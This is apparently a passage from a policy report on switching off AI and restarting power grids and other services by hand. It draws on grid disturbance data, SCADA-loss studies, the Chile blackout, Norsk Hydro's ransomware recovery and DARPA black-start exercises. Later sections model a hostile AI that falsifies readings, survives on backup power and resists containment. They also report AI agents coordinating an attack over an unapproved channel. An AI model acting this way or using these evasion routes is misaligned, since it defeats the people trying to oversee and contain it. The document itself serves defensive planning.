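CISA recognizes that people may lose the skills for manual operation. It recommends training and clear procedures, and says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. A company that followed this advice would be much better prepared for an AI-off restart, though it would still have to show that its manual procedures work together.

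### When the data centres disappear from the grid

Switching off AI would also remove a lot of electricity demand. When demand suddenly falls, power plants briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises because the lines carry less power. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) explains that these swings can cause more equipment to disconnect, which may turn a routine disturbance into a serious one.

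Northern Virginia, which has many data centres, has had three such events. On 10 July 2024 a failed component on a 230-kilovolt line caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. The line's protection cleared each one properly, but the voltage dipped every time, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* confirms the figure and attributes the entire loss to data centres. Bauer's *Data Center Event* (2025) reports that the loss was spread over about 60 connection points, which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each.

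Much of the loss occurred because some data centres switch to backup power if they detect three voltage disturbances within a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. The third disturbance cut demand by about 1,260 megawatts, which did not return for hours. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and was back at 60 within about four minutes. The voltage reached 7 percent above nominal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it.

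A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts. In the third, on 22 July 2026, nearly 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid after a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line. This raised the voltage, which drove off a second group of data centres. PJM, which runs the grid there, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4 percent of its demand at the time. It reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, says the likely cause was how the data centres responded to the voltage disturbance.

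The data centres in these events moved to their own backup power, which exists to keep the computers running. An authority that tried to stop AI by cutting a data centre's grid connection would therefore remove its demand from the grid but might leave the AI running. The company has to shut down the computers, and a zero reading at the substation doesn't prove that it has.

### How much demand can go at once

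Texas has its own grid, which is smaller than Virginia's. ERCOT has calculated that it can lose at most 3,200 megawatts of demand at once without risking unstable frequency (Huang, 2026, *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*). In June 2026, ERCOT proposed making this limit a formal planning criterion. Under an existing rule, new large projects must not connect in a way that lets certain single faults cut off more than 1,000 megawatts.

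ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identifies four groups of large customers that could each exceed the 3,200-megawatt limit in a single disturbance. That calculation assumes that every customer uses its full approved capacity, and in June each group was still below the limit. Huang reports that new transmission equipment and paying power plants to reduce output very quickly would both be ineffective for most of the events that ERCOT tested.

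NERC has not set a single number for the whole continent. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) explains that the danger depends on the size of the loss, the amount of spinning mass on the grid and how far running power plants can reduce their output. The same loss is most dangerous when there is little spinning mass and the plants are already near their minimum output. NERC advises planners to keep the largest credible loss to a level their region can handle.

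Regulators are now writing binding rules, mainly to keep data centres connected during brief voltage dips. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) mentions that the grid has lost demand from data centres and similar users many times since October 2022, during disturbances in which its protection worked correctly. Utility Dive reports that the Texas regulator unanimously approved requirements to stay connected. Facilities that drop off could be ordered to disconnect, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

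NERC's first standards for computational loads passed their final industry ballot in October 2026. They would apply to facilities of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM expects that requirements to stay connected through disturbances will follow in 2027.

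A data centre could obey all the rules on voltage dips and still endanger the grid by shutting down on a government's order. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert sent to power companies in May, is more relevant to a deliberate shutdown. In it, NERC asks planners to find out how fast each facility can reduce and increase its demand, and whether it trains AI, runs finished models or does something else. NERC also advises grid operators to have direct communication with the data centres. Companies had to report their progress by August but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

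### Shutting down in stages

If a grid like that of Texas supplied 10,000 megawatts to AI data centres, switching them all off at once would remove more than three times the demand that ERCOT considers safe to lose. If they shut down in blocks of 500 megawatts, ten minutes apart, the last of the 20 blocks would shut down a little over three hours after the first. During each block's shutdown, the grid could lose another 2,700 megawatts of demand by accident before reaching the limit.

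The pauses would give power plants time to reduce their output. Some plants would have to stop completely, and operators could choose those that are easy to restart. Operators could also correct the voltage in each area before the next block was switched off. The right block size and timing would vary with the hour and season, so the grid operator would need plans for several conditions.

Three hours may be too long if an AI system is causing harm. Authorities could shut down the most dangerous systems first, within the grid's limit, and leave the others for later blocks. This works only if they know which data centres run those systems. If a dangerous system had spread across all the data centres, authorities would have to weigh three more hours of harm against the risk of a blackout.

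In principle, a data centre could stop its AI at once but reduce its electricity use gradually by having its chips perform meaningless calculations. But the chips would still be running, and an inspector could not tell from the electricity meter whether the calculations were meaningless. The method would suit an orderly shutdown by a company that the authorities trust, but would be a poor choice if they suspected that the AI controlled the data centre's software.

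If a hasty shutdown did black out the grid, operators would have to carry out a black start without AI. This would be easier in one respect, because they could leave the AI data centres disconnected until last. As a rule of thumb, each new block of demand should be no more than 5 percent of the generation already running, so reconnecting a single 85-megawatt data centre would require 1,700 megawatts of running plants.

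Operators could not leave every data centre without power, since some also run the ordinary software that telephone networks and banks need. NERC's request for information on how each facility is used would help, particularly if the answers showed which parts of a building run AI. Operators could then power the rest of the building and restore telephone service without restarting the AI.

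## Restarting and running without control computers

A control room that lost its AI would usually still have SCADA and the energy management system (EMS). In 2017, staff from FERC and NERC published a study of a harder case, a black start without SCADA or the EMS. It is the closest study so far to one of a restart without AI.

### What eight utilities said they could do

The study team looked for companies with large responsibilities for the grid, a reputation for competence and experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winter storms. All eight companies it approached volunteered. The team visited each one and read its restoration plans, backup procedures and drill results. It asked about failures ranging from the loss of data from a few substations to the complete loss of the SCADA system.

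All eight companies said they could carry out their plans without SCADA or an EMS, but more slowly and with more people. Some essential steps need neither system. Black-start units and the next units in line are started at their own plants, and specialists join islands on site at the substation. One company didn't use SCADA for any of its restoration steps.

For the remaining steps, people replace the remote controls. An operator who would normally open a breaker from a screen calls a crew at the substation, who open it, read the voltage and report back by phone or radio. Companies send their skilled switching crews to the cranking path first. Once a substation is switched, some companies replace the crew with people who only read meters, often line workers or construction staff, so that the skilled crew can move on. One company's crews always carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles,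 and other companies keep paper diagrams at the substations.

Control room staff mark each change on paper diagrams of the grid. Some companies appoint "pinners", who use coloured pins to show which lines are live. Operators ask the power plants for the frequency, which the plants measure and control themselves. Most companies track each island's spare generating capacity in a spreadsheet, and FERC staff suggested keeping a laminated copy in case the computers fail too.

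Substation meters generally show current in amperes, while control rooms plan in megawatts, so operators have to convert the readings. On a three-phase line the power is √3 × voltage × current, so 500 amperes at 230 kilovolts is about 199 megavolt-amperes, or slightly less in megawatts. Operators keep conversion tables so they don't have to work this out during a restart.

Connecting customers becomes especially laborious because the control room, the substation crew and the power plant have to talk to each other about every block. Suppose a restart takes 200 switching steps and the calls add three minutes to each. If operators take the steps one at a time, the calls add ten hours. If they rebuild four islands in parallel, the delay falls to two and a half hours, but they need four sets of crews and enough working phone lines for all of them.

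### The limits the study found

The companies estimated that full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day even with SCADA, and longer without it. Their substation batteries were typically designed to last at least eight hours, so they could run out before power returned. Some companies had therefore installed generators at every substation on their restoration paths, while others relied on portable generators that would have to be delivered.

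Most of the companies expected traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters. Crews would generally work 12-hour shifts, or 16 hours at most in an emergency. Substations often have a cot or two but rarely enough food, water or toilets for a long stay, and the nearest hotel may have no power either. One company pointed out that fuel deliveries could also depend on electricity, because the pumps that fill the delivery trucks need power and their garage doors may too.

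The whole method relies on voice communication. All eight companies worried that a large emergency would overload the public mobile network. They had radio and satellite systems as alternatives, but some doubted that satellite phones would have enough capacity if everyone used them at once. The delay on satellite calls also makes conversation harder.

Paper also works less well as the grid grows. Early in a restart, operators can compare field readings with simulations they ran beforehand. Once they begin joining large islands, they increasingly need the EMS to calculate what would happen if a line failed. Several companies said that if SCADA were still missing at that stage, they might leave the islands separate so that a new failure would black out only one of them. Customers would have power, but each island would have to rely on its own reserves.

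All of this is what the companies said they could do. Nobody tested it by turning off SCADA and restarting a power plant. Most of the eight had never included a loss of SCADA in their restoration drills, although they had trained for it in normal operation. The few that had practised a black start without SCADA found that they needed better forms for recording meter readings, refresher training for people who don't usually work in substations, and security escorts for the crews. The other companies would probably have found similar problems. Since the team chose the eight partly for their competence, an average utility may well be less prepared.

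### What happened in Ukraine and Chile

FERC staff cited the December 2015 cyber-attack on Ukraine's grid as a reason for the study, because it had shown that operators need another way to monitor and control a grid when SCADA is unavailable. Ukrainian crews restored power within hours by going to substations and closing breakers by hand. But the attackers had cut off local distribution networks while the national grid stayed live, so the crews were reconnecting customers to a working supply, which is much easier than a black start.

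Chile provides a better test. Its national grid collapsed at 15:16 on 25 February 2025 and lost all 11,066 megawatts of demand. Transelec, a transmission company that coordinates the restart in much of the country, lost its SCADA system at the same time.

Transelec's *Comunicaciones durante el evento ocurrido en el SEN el 25 de febrero* (2025), a letter to the national grid coordinator, explains how the company lost and recovered its SCADA control system during the blackout. The batteries in the main control building could not keep SCADA running. A fault in the automatic controls kept the standby generator from starting, and staff began starting it by hand at 15:20. A second control centre at another substation could not start its SCADA software either. Transelec had to call the manufacturer in the United States for help, and SCADA came back at 17:39.

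Transelec had three backups, and each failed for a different reason. Tests might have prevented much of this. According to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*, an audit by the consultancy Quanta Technology concluded that the required tests would have revealed the weaknesses in the building's power supply. TVR reports that Chile's electricity regulator fined two other companies, CGE Transmisión and Engie, more than 4 billion pesos each for failing to maintain backup installations for SCADA.

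If the manufacturer's support staff had needed AI to diagnose the fault, Transelec would have had a hidden dependency on AI, as does a utility whose repair contractor relies on a chatbot.

### Did the loss of SCADA delay Chile's restart?

In *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, Velar (2025), a manager at the grid coordinator, says that a large transmission company lost SCADA for three hours and that this delayed the recovery. Transelec denies that it caused the delay. The company wrote that its crews were already at the substations, where they connected several power plants using local controls, and that it stayed in contact with the coordinator throughout by mobile and satellite phone. It added that full supply returned many hours after SCADA did. This last argument is weak, because a restart that begins an hour late may also finish an hour late.

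Neither side is neutral, since the regulator brought charges against the coordinator and eight companies over the blackout, as La Tercera reports. CNN Chile's *SEC posterga hasta julio alza en cuentas de luz* lists Transelec and the coordinator's board members among the first fined. The most useful evidence is therefore the detailed timeline in the coordinator's official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025).

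Some of the entries support the coordinator. In the Biobío area, Transelec did not begin dividing the dead network into sections until 16:44, almost an hour and a half after the collapse, and the study attributes the delay to the loss of remote control. In the area that includes the Rapel hydroelectric plant, Transelec reported at 16:37 that its part of the network was ready for the restart. The coordinator could not confirm this until 17:38, when Transelec's SCADA signals returned.

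Other entries point to causes that a working SCADA system would not have removed. After all the companies had finished preparing the network, operators at Rapel failed eight times to connect a generator. Two units at the Pehuenche plant each tripped twice, although staff had followed the restoration plan and tried different amounts of load. Four times in 21 minutes, a company in the south connected a line before its neighbour had finished isolating its own section, and the Pilmaiquén plant tripped.

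A failed start at the Charrúa substation may have been connected to missing breaker data. When operators energized the substation at 18:55, the coordinator's screens did not show the state of three of its breakers. The generator supplying the power tripped, and the coordinator presumes that at least one of those breakers was closed when it should have been open. Transelec's SCADA had been back for over an hour by then, but individual substations can stay invisible to operators after the central system recovers, as many in Chile did for the whole restart.

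The entries suggest that lost telemetry delayed some areas by an hour or more early on, and that generators that failed to stay connected caused considerably longer delays later. In Biobío, operators began trying to energize the main substation at 18:00 and succeeded only at 20:09, using a different plant.

Even so, Velar reports that 90 percent of regulated demand was back within nine hours and all demand within 24. This only partly supports what the eight American utilities had said, since Transelec had to work without its central SCADA for a few hours rather than for the whole restart. The exact length of the SCADA outage depends on what counts as its end. Transelec counts to 17:39, when SCADA reconnected to the coordinator. According to the failure study, Transelec also reported at 18:16, exactly three hours after the collapse, that it had recovered SCADA and remote control of its substations,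 which may be where Velar's figure comes from.

Afterwards, the coordinator ordered Transelec to be able to staff 13 named substations for local operation within 30 minutes of losing SCADA. An inspector can check compliance by timing how long staffing takes, while the eight American companies' assurances that they had enough people would be much harder to check.

### From one bad night to several weeks

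A restoration plan ends roughly when operators can return to normal balancing of supply and demand. But the argument's third premise is that whatever people can restart in the AI-off state, they can also keep running in that state, possibly for weeks.

The eight utilities could treat the loss of SCADA as temporary because their IT staff would be repairing it while crews restarted the grid, but nobody would be repairing AI after an order to switch it off.

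In a later review, staff from FERC, NERC and its regional bodies looked at normal operation instead of restarts. They visited nine grid operators and asked how they would assess the state of the grid without the data or software they normally use. The reviewers found the operators ready for limited failures, but concluded that the operators needed to develop other data sources and tools for a serious failure lasting more than two hours.

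The work gets harder the longer it lasts. A crew can work one 16-hour shift, but not 20 in a row. Operators can put off a repair for a day, but by the third week they have a long list of repairs and less equipment in reserve. They also have to resume the planning they could ignore on the night of the blackout, such as deciding which plants may close for maintenance next month.

### How many people it takes

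A utility that loses remote control of 60 substations and wants two people at each, around the clock in 12-hour shifts, would need 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 people a day.

That figure leaves out rest days. A week has 14 twelve-hour shifts. A person who averages 42 hours a week covers three and a half of them, so each position needs four people to keep it filled around the clock. The 60 substations have 120 positions, which require 480 people. If a tenth of the staff are ill or on leave at any time, the utility needs about 533.

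For the first week, the utility could manage with far fewer people: 280 would be enough if everyone worked six 12-hour shifts. But few people can work 72 hours a week for long, especially when a mistake with a high-voltage switch can kill them. A utility with 280 qualified people could therefore pass a week-long test and still run out of rested staff in the second or third week of a real shutdown.

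The utility can also cover the substations with fewer people. One company in the 2017 study had divided its substations into bases, which crews would staff all the time, and others, which crews would inspect on fixed routes. If 20 of the 60 substations were bases, staffing them would take 80 people a day. Ten two-person crews on each shift could visit the other 40, four substations per crew, which adds 40 people a day. The total of 120 is half the original number, and the permanent roster falls from 480 to 240. But control room operators would learn the state of those 40 substations only when a crew came by, perhaps every three hours.

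A utility that lost its AI but kept SCADA would need none of these crews. It might need more people in the control room to prepare forecasts or sort alarms. If ten tasks had depended on AI and each now needed one person on duty around the clock, the utility would need 40 people, a twelfth of the 480. They could still be hard to find, because training a forecaster or dispatcher takes much longer than training someone to read a meter and report the number.

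### Deciding what to leave undone

The utility can plan for a reduced service level instead of replacing everything the AI did. This level is the amount of service it commits to provide for a set time, such as 95 percent of normal demand for six weeks. The utility then has to decide which functions it can drop.

A useful way to decide is by how long the grid can go without each function before customers notice. The times in the table are rough and would vary by company.

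| Function | How long the grid can go without it | What could replace an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting faulty lines | A fraction of a second | Relays with fixed settings |
| Matching generation to demand | Seconds | Generator controls and manual dispatch |
| Checking what would happen if a line failed | Minutes to hours | The EMS, or studies prepared in advance |
| Choosing tomorrow's power plants | About a day | The plan for a similar past day, with more reserve |
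| Predicting equipment faults | Weeks | Inspections at fixed intervals |
| Finding errors in market prices | Months | Corrections to bills after the shutdown |

The first two functions can never stop, so a company that gave them to AI would need a replacement that takes over automatically. People could take over the next two if they had the tools and recent practice. The last two can stop for a while, but not indefinitely. Even a requirement to run by hand for 72 hours would not test them, because three days without fault prediction would probably do no visible harm.

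Dropping a function can also reduce how much electricity the utility can supply. Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts. An AI forecast is usually within 2 percent, so operators keep 200 megawatts in reserve to cover the error. A forecast made by hand is usually within 5 percent, so they need 500 megawatts. On most days they can start another plant to provide the extra 300 megawatts. On the coldest day of the year every plant may already be running, and then operators can serve only 9,700 megawatts.

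If the 3 percent shortfall lasted all day and the utility shared it equally by cutting off one group of customers after another, each customer would lose power for about 43 minutes. Most households could cope with that, but a hospital with a weak standby generator might not. The utility therefore has to decide in advance which customers to exempt, and everyone else will have slightly longer cuts.

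The same reasoning applies to other services. A bank could stop offering new loans for a month and still process wages. A hospital could postpone routine operations, but some of them would become urgent if the shutdown continued. A service level therefore needs an end date, after which the company has to restore some of the functions it dropped.

### Norsk Hydro's weeks on paper

On 19 March 2019 the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro found that attackers had encrypted files on thousands of its computers and were demanding a ransom. It refused to pay and shut down its networks and servers. The attack affected all 35,000 employees in 40 countries, and in the first days they worked with pen and paper (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*).

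Most of Hydro's factories could keep working at first after the attack because they were not directly connected to the company's central IT platform. But according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, they could not open their customer lists or order books, and employees searched through wastepaper baskets for printed copies. Even with working machines, a factory will soon have to stop if its staff don't know who ordered which aluminium profiles.

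The worst-hit business was Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers, builders and others. Hydro published output figures during the recovery.

| Date in 2019 | Days since the attack | Three main extrusion units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 2 | About 50% (Extruded Solutions as a whole) | Included in the figure for the whole business |
| 27 March | 8 | Increasing | 20% |
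| 28 March | 9 | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 5 April | 17 | About 90% | About 75% |

The first figure comes from Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019), and those for 27 and 28 March come from Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. By 5 April, Hydro described the business as close to normal, but with many workarounds that varied from plant to plant. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* reports that the company's four other business areas were already producing at normal capacity, with manual workarounds.

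Recovering the computers took much longer than recovering production. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that most of the group had to work for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown its computers and phones out of the window. More than three months after the attack, the BBC reported in *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* that full recovery was still many months away.

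Hydro paid for this mostly in labour and lost business, and put the total cost at around 800 million kroner. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) attributes 400 to 450 million of that to the first quarter, which ended less than two weeks after the attack. Extrusion sales for the quarter fell by 8 percent from a year earlier, from 362,000 to 333,000 tonnes, but the company had already planned to sell somewhat less. Hydro also postponed its full quarterly results, which could wait, to 5 June.

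Hydro was rebuilding its computers throughout, with help from Microsoft, so the rise in output reflects both better improvisation and restored computers. The output figures, though encouraging, therefore don't show that people could have run the factories by hand at 90 percent indefinitely. The rest of the world was also working normally, so Hydro's staff could use WhatsApp groups to stay in touch and local print shops to produce warning signs. In a general AI shutdown, suppliers, customers and outside experts would all have problems of their own.

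A factory can also stop a production line and start it again later, as many of Hydro's factories did. A grid operator that could supply only half of normal demand would have to choose who went without electricity.

Differences between Hydro's plants may be more useful than company-wide averages. The plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium was largely unaffected because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday morning. Because the printing was routine, the plant had a paper copy no more than a week out of date when the attack came without warning.

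Hydro's hydroelectric plants escaped the attack because Norway's emergency preparedness rules require companies to keep the systems that run such plants separate from their other IT. Hydro had to comply long before anyone knew which attack would come. This is some of the best evidence for an AI-off restart duty, since a rule about system design protected a service in a real emergency. But the rule protected the plants by keeping the attackers out, so the attack did not test whether the plants' staff could work without computers.

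At other plants, by contrast, Molland said that Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had experience running them manually, and that "a few too many buttons" had disappeared from the equipment. Retired employees came back to help, though Molland thought newspaper headlines about pensioners saving the company overstated their role. Hydro concluded that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

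### Milder than losing SCADA, or worse

The more optimistic of two ways to apply this evidence to AI is that losing AI would be less serious than losing SCADA. Operators would keep their screens, remote controls and the EMS. They would lose forecasts, recommendations and some early warnings, but could work much as they did ten years ago. On this reading, a company that can restart its grid with paper diagrams and telephones can surely restart it with everything except its newest software.

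On a pessimistic reading, this is true only while the older tools and the people who know them remain. Companies adopt AI partly to save money, and they save most when they stop paying for whatever it replaced. A utility might cancel the licence for its old forecasting program, let its EMS models go out of date and leave posts empty when dispatchers retire. If it then lost its AI, its screens would still work, but nobody there could decide what to do with them. That could be worse than losing SCADA in 2017, when experienced operators could still direct crews over the phone.

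For most grids the optimistic reading is probably still correct, because AI in control rooms has mainly produced forecasts and advice. Hydro's experience suggests that the pessimistic reading could become correct without anyone intending it. Removing each button presumably made sense as a way to save money. The company realized what it had lost only when it needed the buttons, and it was lucky that some of the people who had used them were still alive, healthy and willing to come back. A company that had switched to AI 30 years earlier would have few such people left.

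The third premise is therefore not true in general. Being able to restart a service is some evidence that people can run it for a day or two, but running it for weeks depends on the size of the roster, the agreed service level and whether anyone has kept the old skills. A company can check most of this without switching anything off. It can record, for each task that AI performs, whether the previous tool still works, how many people have used that tool in the past year, and whether there are at least four of them, the minimum needed to cover one position around the clock.

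## Restarting when the AI may be hostile

The argument's fourth premise is that nothing would work against an AI-off restart while it is under way. The generators that kept tripping in Chile and the breaker that stuck at Quarantine Power Station delayed restarts, but nothing was working to keep them out of service. The premise is a fair assumption if a faulty update or a legal dispute stopped the AI, but a poor one if the authorities switched it off because it was acting against people. AI agents have already acted together against real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated the July attack on Hugging Face over several days, using a message board that nobody had approved.

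### When the readings may be false

A broken meter usually shows no reading or an absurd one, so the control room sends a crew to check it, but a meter that an attacker has altered can show an ordinary voltage. Restoration models generally assume that operators know the state of the network and can see and control all of it. Stamber, Arguello and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Intentional Threats* that under some threats operators cannot be sure of this.

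False data can stop a restart without damaging any equipment. If a screen shows that a dead substation has power, operators won't try to restore it. Forecasts can also be falsified. If operators reconnect a block of customers forecast to draw 8 megawatts and it draws 16, the frequency will fall about twice as far as they planned. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) warns that plans based on falsified forecasts can end in failed attempts to reconnect customers.

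Backups may be unreliable too. A company that reinstalls last month's copy of its control software also reinstalls anything an attacker had changed by then. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but it may leave out a substation that has opened since. Paper records printed before the tampering began are safer because nobody can alter them remotely.

Spare black-start units are also less useful if the AI is hostile. They help only to the extent that they fail independently, and an attacker can leave them alone during every test and then disable them all at once.

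Finally, the restart may help the AI, which needs electricity, working computers and usually a network. A successful restart supplies all of them, so an AI that the authorities have contained might become active again.

### Black starts under attack on Plum Island

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has rehearsed for part of this problem. Its RADICS programme (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems) aimed to make a black start possible during a cyberattack. The programme ran from 2016 to 2020, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), and included seven exercises, the last five on Plum Island, an isolated government site off Long Island. It cost $118 million and involved 15 utilities, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*.

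Researchers built small but real substations on the island and linked them with power lines. Utility staff then tried to restart this grid while professional hackers attacked it. Other researchers supplied experimental tools for finding infected equipment, isolating healthy equipment and working out what the attackers had done.

Reporters watched part of the fourth exercise, which ran from 1 to 7 November 2018 and involved more than 100 people. In the scenario, a cyberattack had blacked out the region a month earlier, so the batteries at power plants and substations were flat. *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes a live 13,200-volt grid divided between two mock utilities. The energy secretary had ordered Utility B to keep one derelict building powered no matter what. The organizers put inflatable tube dancers on it so everyone could see from a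 distance whether the power was on.

Utility B assumed from the start that its computers were untrustworthy and sent people to operate the switches by hand, as Ukrainian crews had done in 2015. Utility A helped by building a cranking path from a diesel generator. The grid had only 40 or 50 breakers, and the attackers had tampered with some of them. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that the teams were still struggling to stabilize the grid on the sixth day.

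Operators needed six days to restore both utilities and the building, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018). An attack then blacked out Utility B. They had to route power to the building from Utility A, one substation at a time, and succeeded by the end of the seventh day.

Seven days is not an estimate of how long a real restart would take, because the hackers made their attacks harder whenever the defenders did well. Defense One concluded that this nearly guaranteed a narrow success. Researchers also lost one day to a false alarm, when they mistook an oddity in the grid's normal behaviour for an attack. That figure is more useful, because once people know that an attacker is present, they have to investigate ordinary faults as possible attacks, and a black start produces many such faults.

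Some of the attacks were simple. Hackers dimmed the screen of one device, and a crew wasted time diagnosing it as dead. They also made a closed breaker appear open. In another exercise, the defenders restored the whole grid, but it collapsed again moments later.

The final exercise, in October 2020, lasted five days and involved three mock utilities. DARPA gives no restoration times, but reports that utility volunteers and the National Guard ran the tools themselves. In 2018 the researchers had often needed to come and adjust the tools, which meant waiting an hour or two for the ferry. In a national blackout, a few experts might have to serve hundreds of substations.

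### Finding out what is true

The defenders dealt with false data mainly by measuring the grid a second time, with equipment that had no connection to the first set. Some of their sensors used basic physical tests instead of the grid's digital signals. A hacker who can change the number on a screen cannot remotely change what a separate voltmeter reads on the line. The teams also used phones and radios on their own local networks.

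They cleaned each substation of malware before connecting it to the others, since an infected substation could reinfect a clean one almost as soon as they were connected. Crews could also switch a breaker to local control. According to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020), most breakers then ignore commands from SCADA. This is a simple defence against remote attack, but somebody has to be at the substation to operate the breaker.

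Cleaning becomes less reliable as the grid grows. Suppose an attacker has altered 60 substations and crews have a 95 percent chance of finding each alteration. The chance of finding all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. For ten altered substations, the chance of finding them all is about 60 percent. These figures assume that the crews' mistakes are unrelated. If every crew uses the same method and the attacker knows how to defeat it, the crews could miss all 60.

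Some of the tools would be a problem for an AI-off restart because they used machine learning. GridState, which tracked the true state of the grid for the defenders, used it to spot unusual network traffic, and another sensor used it to detect abnormal software from a controller's radio signals. An order to turn off all AI would ban both, but one limited to language models and agents would allow them. Lawmakers would have good reason to choose the narrower order, or to exempt simple detection tools that run on isolated equipment. If they did neither, a utility would need people who could check the grid with ordinary meters.

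Independent sensors on the power lines don't cover equipment inside the power plants. A turbine will not start, by hand or automatically, if its temperature sensor reports a dangerous value. Control Global's *Can the grid be restarted after a cyber attack* (2018) argues that the Plum Island test did not address such sensors, most of which cannot authenticate their readings. False data could therefore still block a manual start. Staff would need a second thermometer and the authority to rely on it when it contradicts the turbine's sensor.

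When RADICS ended, engineers still could not easily examine an infected grid device to see what the attacker had done to it. A utility that lost SCADA or its energy management system could also need weeks to build a new computer model of its grid by hand, though researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a prototype that could build one in minutes on a laptop.

The Department of Energy has continued the practice through Liberty Eclipse, its annual exercise on Plum Island. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) reports more than 300 participants on site at the latest one. That is still a small share of the people who would have to restart a national grid, and a PJM trainer who advised DARPA worried that earlier participants' skills would fade.

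### How an AI opponent would differ

The attackers in RADICS were people, and they wanted the exercise to continue. They had prepared about ten days' worth of attacks for a seven-day event and planned to save some for next time. Liberty Eclipse also uses human attackers, who use known techniques. A capable AI system might attack hundreds of substations at once, exploit previously unknown flaws, and have no reason to ease off when the defenders fell behind. RADICS provides no evidence about how utilities would cope with such an attack.

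The RAND exercises included an AI opponent, but they were tabletop games in which players did not restore any real systems. Players in one game expected a rogue AI to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making any response hard to coordinate. Smith and colleagues also report that the players wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one.

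An AI opponent could be weaker than a human one in one respect. Foreign hackers can keep working while their target has no power, but an AI system that ran only in the blacked-out region would have stopped. Malicious software it had left behind could still interfere, but could not plan new attacks. The first hours of the restart might then be easier than they were on Plum Island, and the danger would grow as operators reconnected computers. Operators would lose this advantage if copies of the system were running in another country or on backup power.

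### Removing the threat first

Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax the measures that contain it. If they restore the same computers and networks while the AI system can still run on them, they recreate the situation that made the shutdown necessary, and all the disruption of the shutdown will have achieved only a delay.

How hard it is to restart depends on why people lost control of the AI. In an accidental loss of control, the AI systems are not trying to defeat their operators. They may, for example, interact with one another faster than anyone can supervise, and cutting the connection between them stops the problem. Gruetzemacher would handle such cases with automatic cut-offs, similar to the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. People could reset the cut-offs fairly quickly, running the affected systems in a restricted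 "safe mode" until they had checked them.

In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system is deliberately undermining human control and may adapt to the response. The authorities would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that it was safe to lift. A quick reset, which is the right response to an accident, would be a serious mistake here.

Responders may not know which case they face. The RAND players wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack but had none. Officials who mistake a hostile system for an accident may let it back in, while treating an accident as hostile may needlessly leave people without power for days. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework includes no method for telling the two apart.

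It also leaves open how anyone would verify that a threat has gone. A search that finds no hostile system doesn't prove that there isn't one, so a rule that forbids any restart until the threat is gone could keep a grid shut down indefinitely. Gruetzemacher's surest remedy is to leave some containment in place permanently or to replace the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher considers this unlikely unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

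### Two people to authorize a reboot

Gruetzemacher also proposes that large energy systems should have a physical emergency shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and that rebooting them should require "dual control multi-factor physical authentication". Two authorized people would each have to prove their identity in more than one way, including with something physical, such as a key. An AI system could not then restart a power station just by stealing passwords or imitating a manager's voice.

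The proposal is a single sentence, offered as an example that experts would need to develop. Two people looking at the same false screen may both approve a bad decision. The rule would protect more if each had a separate source of information, for instance if one were in the control room and the other at the substation with a meter. The locks must also work in a blackout. An electronic lock that checks identities over the internet would create another circular dependency.

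Dual control can also delay a legitimate restart. If each of two keyholders can reach the plant within an hour 90 percent of the time, both will manage it only 81 percent of the time. With four keyholders, any two of whom may authorize the restart, the chance rises to 99.6 percent. But four keyholders also give an attacker more people to deceive or threaten.

The rule would also have to define a reboot. Operators at Chile's Rapel plant failed eight times to connect a generator, and needing a new authorization for each attempt would have slowed them further. One authorization could cover a plant's whole restart, but anyone reconnecting its computers to an outside network would first need a new one.

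### Speed against caution

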